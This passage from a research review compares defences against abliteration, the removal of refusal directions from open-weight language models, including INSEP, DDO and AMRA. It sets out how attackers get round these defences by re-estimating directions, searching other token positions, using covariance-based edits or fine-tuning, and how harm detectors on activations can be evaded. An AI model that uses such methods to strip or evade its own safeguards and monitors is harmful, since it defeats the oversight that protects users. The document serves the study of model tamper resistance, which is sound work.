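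Another possible explanation for the result on the defended model is that refusal there may depend on several directions, or on information that later layers take from other tokens. Deleting any single direction would then fail to stop refusal. Brugere and colleagues did not report a direction whose deletion does stop the defended model from refusing, which would have been a useful control. Without one, we cannot tell whether the whitened direction is irrelevant to refusal or contributes to it, but deleting it alone is not enough.

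The whitened direction may reflect more than topic. Schwarz's whitened probe also separated harmful from harmless requests about the same topics, though with different models and training data.

The comparison also covers only one layer of one model with about a billion parameters, and only rank-one edits, which each delete a single direction. It does not cover the case in which only the covariances differ.

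### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that a model can represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its tendency to refuse. A detector might therefore still find the harmfulness signal when the tendency to refuse is gone.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the fixed text that follows it. Their NeurIPS slides show that at the end of the request, harmful prompts that the model had wrongly answered were closer to harmful prompts it had refused than to harmless prompts it had answered. At the end of the fixed text, the reverse was true. Activations thus grouped prompts by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's behaviour at the second.

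Zhao and colleagues also tested what each direction does. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

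The refusal direction therefore favoured "No" for both kinds of request. Since "No" is also a word of refusal, we can learn little from these answers about whether the direction changed the model's judgement of harm. The harmfulness direction's effect is more informative because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal. Adding this direction to the activations for ordinary harmless requests could also make models refuse them, which suggests that refusal depends on the model's judgement of harm.

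The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and almost perpendicular at layer 27. They found a similar structure in five model families. Brugere and colleagues tested layer 8 of a smaller, 16-layer Llama. If that model resembles the larger one, the two signals may still have been closely linked at that depth, which could help explain why deleting the whitened direction weakened refusal in the undefended model.

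The angles are weaker evidence of separate concepts than the behavioural tests. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine of only about 0.1 between the directions in Llama 2, but they computed them at different token positions. Llorente-Saguer found an angle of about 73 degrees between two directions that both detected harm at the same layer, one taken from the last token and the other from the highest value of each coordinate across all tokens.

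### Detection after refusal is removed

Llorente-Saguer compared three versions of models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families: a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and an abliterated version. Directions fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts had a mean AUC of 0.982. The abliterated versions had AUCs within 0.003 of the instruction-trained versions.

The base models scored about as well, and AUCs varied by at most 0.013 within a family. A model can therefore represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts before developers train it to refuse, and still represent it after someone removes its refusals.

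Deleting a refusal direction can still make harm harder to detect at the position where the direction was estimated. In the four instruction-trained models, Llorente-Saguer deleted the difference in means at the last token and fitted new detectors to what remained. The AUC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for detectors at the last token, but changed by at most 0.02 for detectors that took the highest values across all tokens.

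AUCs close to 1 can also hide practical differences. Llorente-Saguer's figures imply that, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a simple difference-in-means detector at a fixed layer had a detection rate 4 to 13 percentage points lower in the abliterated versions. The prompts were single, clearly written requests in English, so the results may not hold for disguised requests or long conversations.

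Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The models' internal judgement of harmfulness changed very little.

These results show that refusals can be removed without removing the information that a prompt is harmful. An attacker who only wants the model to comply may therefore not need to hide a difference in covariance, which can require a label-free linear eraser to remove many dimensions from the activations.

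### When covariance is taken into account

Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026) found in *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* that taking covariance into account removed refusal from undefended models more fully than using the means alone.

The means also differed in those models, so this does not show that a difference in covariance would be enough by itself. But it weakens any general conclusion drawn from the failure of the whitened direction, which uses the covariance only to choose one direction.

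Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against this attack. They knew of no attack that edits a model's weights using a non-linear estimate of how it refuses, but they described one as a likely future threat. They present INSEP as a way to make attacks that rely on estimating a direction harder, not as a defence against every attacker.

### Why a quadratic score is not an edit

A linear score wᵀx increases fastest in the direction w at every activation x, so fitting a linear detector gives one candidate direction to edit for all prompts. Deleting that direction may not remove refusals, as the INSEP test showed.

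A quadratic score xᵀAx, with A symmetric, increases fastest in the direction Ax, which depends on the prompt. These directions average to 0 over a class centred on 0, as in the earlier example of x₁², so averaging them does not produce a single direction either.

In the earlier example of two bell curves, the harmful prompts have the wider curve. To look typically harmless, a harmful prompt at +4 has to move left and one at −4 has to move right, so shifting every prompt by the same amount cannot work for both. A shift of −4 would bring the first prompt to the centre but send the second to −8, where it would look even more harmful.

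Deleting the whole direction is a fixed edit that would hide the classes' difference in variance from any detector, but it would not necessarily make the model comply. Suppose harmful prompts vary less along the direction than harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever a prompt lies near the centre. Deleting the direction would put every prompt at the centre, so the model would refuse everything. The effect of an edit depends on how later layers use the activation, which the detector's score does not measure.

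Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares how well linear and non-linear methods recover a concept from each layer. Where the non-linear method does much better, the paper predicts that steering is unlikely to work, even though the information is present. Shafran and Geva found that even a linear direction can promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another.

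A suitable edit may still exist. A model's layers are non-linear, so changing their weights can affect different prompts in different ways. The model's last step is also linear, so the model must first convert any covariance signal it uses for refusal into a difference that a linear function can detect. A fixed direction may therefore be hard to find only in the layers before that conversion.

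## What does hiding the mean cost an attacker, and what does it leave open?

Defences that hide or corrupt the difference in means can stop most automated abliteration. In the best results, they reduce harm after an attack by more than 80% while keeping the model useful. The protection weakens when an attacker re-estimates the direction or searches other token positions, and brief fine-tuning removes nearly all of it.

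### Scoring harm and usefulness together

Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks they used edit the weights to remove refusal directions, and the fifth, prefilling, begins the model's reply with words of agreement. INSEP had the lowest average harm score, 0.083, compared with 0.499 for the undefended models.

A low harm score alone does not show that a defence works, because a model that refuses everything or writes gibberish also scores close to 0. For example, latent adversarial training (LAT), a general safety method, cut harm to 0.003 in Llama 3.2 1B, but the model then refused about 87 per cent of the harmless prompts in the test. Brugere and colleagues therefore ranked defences by a composite score:

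Composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, directness is the share that answer the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts refused. MMLU is a test of general knowledge. Because the composite uses the minimum of the three behaviour scores, fluent writing cannot offset refusals of harmless prompts. For INSEP on Qwen2.5 7B, average harm was 0.075 and MMLU did not fall. Over-refusal was 0.064, which gave the lowest behaviour score, 0.936, so the composite was 0.925 × 0.936 = 0.865.

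The table gives averages over the eight models (seven for AMRA). The last column uses each model's most harmful attack instead of the average over attacks. ART trains a model against simulated abliteration. Representation rerouting and Booster, like LAT, are broader safety methods.

| Defence | Average harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
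| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

AMRA had the second-lowest harm but the lowest average composite, because many of its replies were incoherent or did not answer the question. INSEP had weaknesses too. In Mistral 7B, its average harm was 0.29 and its composite was barely higher than ART's (0.629 against 0.614). In Phi-4, it raised over-refusal from 10 to 22 per cent.

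The gaps between defences depend partly on how Brugere and colleagues ran the rival methods. They used default settings and rebuilt ReFAT, ART and AMRA from the published descriptions. When they tried 100 configurations of several methods on Qwen2.5 7B, the best composite score rose from the default 0.459 to 0.763 for representation rerouting, from 0.416 to 0.743 for AMRA, and from 0.864 to 0.949 for INSEP. INSEP still scored highest of the three, but by a smaller margin.

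Truong's own tests also found that AMRA substantially weakened one model, Gemma 2 9B. Besides the large fall in its mathematics scores, its MMLU accuracy fell from 74.1 to 69.3 per cent, and it needed 18 per cent more bits to encode ordinary text, which means it predicted the text less well. AMRA raised the model's refusal score after abliteration from −16.0 to −1.3. The score was about 7 without an attack, so abliteration still removed much of the tendency to refuse.

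### One estimate or several

Muhamed and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers after an attack. In Llama 3 8B, DDO reduced it from 85.1 to 1.8 per cent under standard abliteration. They then let the attacker re-estimate the difference in means after each deletion, for up to eight rounds. Attack success rose to 65 per cent against DDO and 58 per cent against RepBend, the best of the trained defences, which reshapes the model's activations by fine-tuning.

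The next table compares these defences with ReFAT and Circuit Breakers, another name for representation rerouting. Heretic is a public tool that automates the search for an effective edit. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model answered in full before any attack.

| Defence | Standard attack | Heretic | Repeated re-estimation | Harmless prompts answered |
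|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | not reported | 94.8% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |

The 65 per cent figure comes from a version of DDO with more varied decoys, and only one automated judge scored the repeated attack, while three scored the standard one. These differences are too small to explain a rise from 1.8 to 65 per cent. A defence can make the first estimate fail and still leave enough of the signal for later estimates to succeed.

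ReFAT did well against the standard attack in Muhamed and colleagues' tests, but in those by Brugere and colleagues, models trained with it were more harmful on average than undefended models. Muhamed and colleagues used a published ReFAT model, while Brugere and colleagues trained their own on other base models. A defence's score in one paper is therefore a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Brugere and colleagues finished their experiments before DDO appeared, so they did not test it against INSEP.

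### Other token positions

INSEP normally brings the means together only at the last token of the prompt. Brugere and colleagues let an attacker use any of the last five positions in Llama 3.2 1B. The simplest attack produced harm of 0.039 at the last position and a maximum of 0.128 at the position before it. When they also searched over layers and used three kinds of attack, the worst-case harm was 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model.

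Training INSEP on all five positions lowered the worst case to 0.133. The composite score hardly changed (0.671 against 0.667), so the defence can cover more positions without an obvious loss of usefulness, at least in this small model. But training took 500 steps instead of 150. The training needed grows with the number of positions, and a long prompt has many more than five.

The result also limits how much we can learn from measuring covariance at one position. If the means agree at the last token but differ at the token before it, an attacker doesn't need second-order statistics.

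### Fine-tuning and the original weights

Fine-tuning does not require estimating any direction, so hiding the difference in means does not hinder it. In Llama 3.2 1B, Brugere and colleagues found that 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning brought every defence to within 0.07 of the undefended model's harm score of 0.727. INSEP scored 0.717, compared with 0.146 under the worst abliteration attack. Four of the seven defences scored slightly worse than no defence.

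Defences built to withstand fine-tuning have not solved the problem either. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found current defences largely unsuccessful. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) explains that a defender has to settle on a defence before release, while an attacker chooses afterwards how long to train. So a defence that holds for 100 training steps may fail after 1,000.

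Such defences can also be vulnerable to abliteration. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that abliteration succeeded 76 per cent of the time against one of them, TAR, and 80 per cent against another, SEAM. Adding ART lowered these rates to 55 and 64 per cent. On a model with no other defence, ART cut the rate from 93 to 49 per cent.

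An alternative to protecting refusal is to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering whole scientific fields out of the training data can make a model's safeguards more durable. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that changing how an unfiltered model's weights were parameterised could easily reproduce the resistance attributed to such filtering. How quickly a model relearns a behaviour depends on how its weights respond to training, as well as on what it knows.

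None of the defences against abliteration helps if the original weights are public, because an attacker can abliterate those instead. Truong therefore intends AMRA for developers who have not yet released a model. Muhamed and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker does not have the undefended version. They also suggest that hosting platforms could apply DDO to models that users upload, but this would help only if the undefended version were not available elsewhere. All these experiments used models that were already public as stand-ins for future releases.

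### Is a higher cost worth having?

The case for these defences depends on how people obtain models without refusals. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 8,600 safety-modified models in public repositories, over half of them packaged for consumer hardware. They argue that most tampering relies on public tools that need no expertise or training, and that a defence is worthwhile if it makes those tools unreliable.

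The results with Heretic are the best evidence for this view. It was the most harmful attack on every undefended model Brugere and colleagues tested, with an average harm score of 0.820, which INSEP reduced to 0.081. Collecting more data may not help a user of such tools either. When Muhamed and colleagues raised the number of prompts per class from 32 to 1,024, attack success against DDO stayed between 6 and 12 per cent with no steady rise. A decoy shifts the true difference in means, so more prompts only make the estimate of that shifted difference more precise.

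Critics can point out that one capable person can remove a model's refusals and publish the result, after which anyone can download it and nobody can recall it. Brugere and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker has unlimited computing power, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. Heretic took 4 to 21 times as long as simple ablation in their tests, but the extra time matters little for a single public release.

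The other objection is that a better estimator will find any signal still present in the activations. Brugere and colleagues raised it against ReFAT, but it also applies to INSEP, because a whitened classifier still had an AUC of 0.999 after INSEP was applied. For DDO, the rise in attack success to 65 per cent under repeated re-estimation is direct evidence for the objection. Attack success reached 86 and 92 per cent against two linear disguises that Muhamed and colleagues tried, once the attacker re-estimated the direction.

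Defenders can reply that a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts need not control refusal. Deleting the whitened direction left INSEP's harm score at 0.036. They can also point out that repeated attacks damage the model, perhaps more than an attacker who wants a capable assistant may accept. After eight rounds against DDO, the model's conversation quality was 5.8 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for the original model.

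The objection is plausible for INSEP but untested, because Brugere and colleagues did not try an attacker who optimises a direction on the defended model. Most of their attacks also estimated directions from prompts that largely overlapped INSEP's training data. The failure of these attacks is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who knows the defence and works around it.

The fine-tuning result makes this dispute less important for skilled attackers, who do not need an estimator. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make harmful tampering "sufficiently onerous". By that standard, hiding the mean is useful if it delays the first copy with the safeguard removed or deters people who would have used an automated tool. None of these experiments measures either effect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026)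 sets a stricter standard for developers, who should test a safeguard against the full range of possible changes to a model, including fine-tuning, pruning and merging with other models. It notes that current safeguards typically fail across that range.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) trains a model to behave normally as released but to give fluent, wrong answers to hazardous questions once someone removes its refusals. It does not try to prevent that removal. In seven of eight models, 51 to 90 per cent of answers to such questions then contained a fatal error, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models whose refusals had also been removed. However, combining 64 answers from one model still recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3 per cent of the prompts. The defence also fails if the original weights are public, but it does not depend on hiding any difference between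 harmful and harmless activations.

### What would equal covariances add?

INSEP could be extended to match the covariances as well as the means. The extension would first have to finish matching the means, because INSEP leaves a gap between them in directions of low variance, and a linear classifier can still use that gap.

Matching both the mean and covariance of harmful and harmless activations at a layer would prevent quadratic predictors from telling the two classes apart there. It would also block the optimal-transport attack, which maps the mean and covariance of harmful activations onto those of harmless ones, because the map changes nothing if these already agree. Attacks that look at local groups of activations could still work, because a set of activations with several distinct clusters can have the same overall mean and covariance as a set with none.

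The model must still refuse, so at the layers where refusal depends on the activation, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts would have to move into third or higher moments. An activation with d = 4,096 dimensions has 11.5 billion distinct third-order moments and 11.7 trillion fourth-order ones. An attacker who assumed nothing about where the difference lay would need on the order of d³ examples, or about 69 billion prompts, to learn a cubic rule.

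This figure overstates the protection if the difference is concentrated in a few directions. Suppose that harmful prompts have a skewness of 1 along some direction and harmless ones a skewness of 0, with equal means and variances. For 300 prompts from a normal distribution, the standard error of the skewness is about √(6/300) = 0.14, so an attacker who looked along that direction would easily see the difference. Finding the direction is the hard part, but the attacker can search for it using the downloaded later layers as well as sampled activations.

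The defender would face a sampling problem too. INSEP compares only 64 prompts per class at each step, so a loss on the full covariance matrix would mostly reflect sampling noise unless the defender corrected for it. Even with INSEP's extended pool of 5,056 prompts per class, the smallest detectable variance ratio in 2,048 dimensions is 1.64 by the isotropic formula. The true figure is probably higher, because most of those prompts are paraphrases or translations of others. Someone with 50,000 prompts per class could detect ratios down to about 1.20, and so might find differences that the defender could not.

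Matching more statistics may also make the model less useful. AMRA did more damage in Gemma, where it replaced more directions per matrix. But extending INSEP to five token positions did not lower its composite score. We can't infer from either result what happens when training constrains the covariance.

Matching the covariances could also backfire, as it did in the image experiments with QLEACE. A model that recognises harmful prompts can move each class's activations differently during training, as QLEACE did, and this may leave a new trace of the class in higher moments.

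Brugere and colleagues suggest the more limited step of collapsing the separation along several axes jointly instead of one. They think their method for choosing prompts could be adapted to do this, but they describe the idea as untested.

### The defender's own detectors

Because INSEP leaves harmful and harmless prompts separable, a company that runs the defended model on its own computers can still use the activations to detect harmful prompts. It would have to replace any detector based on the difference in means with a whitened one fitted to the defended model. That detector would still work on prompts like those in the test, but it might be less accurate on harder prompts on matched topics.

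This benefit does not extend to people who download the model to misuse it, since they can switch the detector off.

A defence that matched every moment at a layer would also stop the company's detectors from working there. The company could read a later layer, where the decision to refuse becomes linearly readable, but detecting that decision adds little to watching whether the model refuses. Signals from the middle layers are more useful because they can show that a prompt is harmful even when a jailbreak gets the model to answer it.
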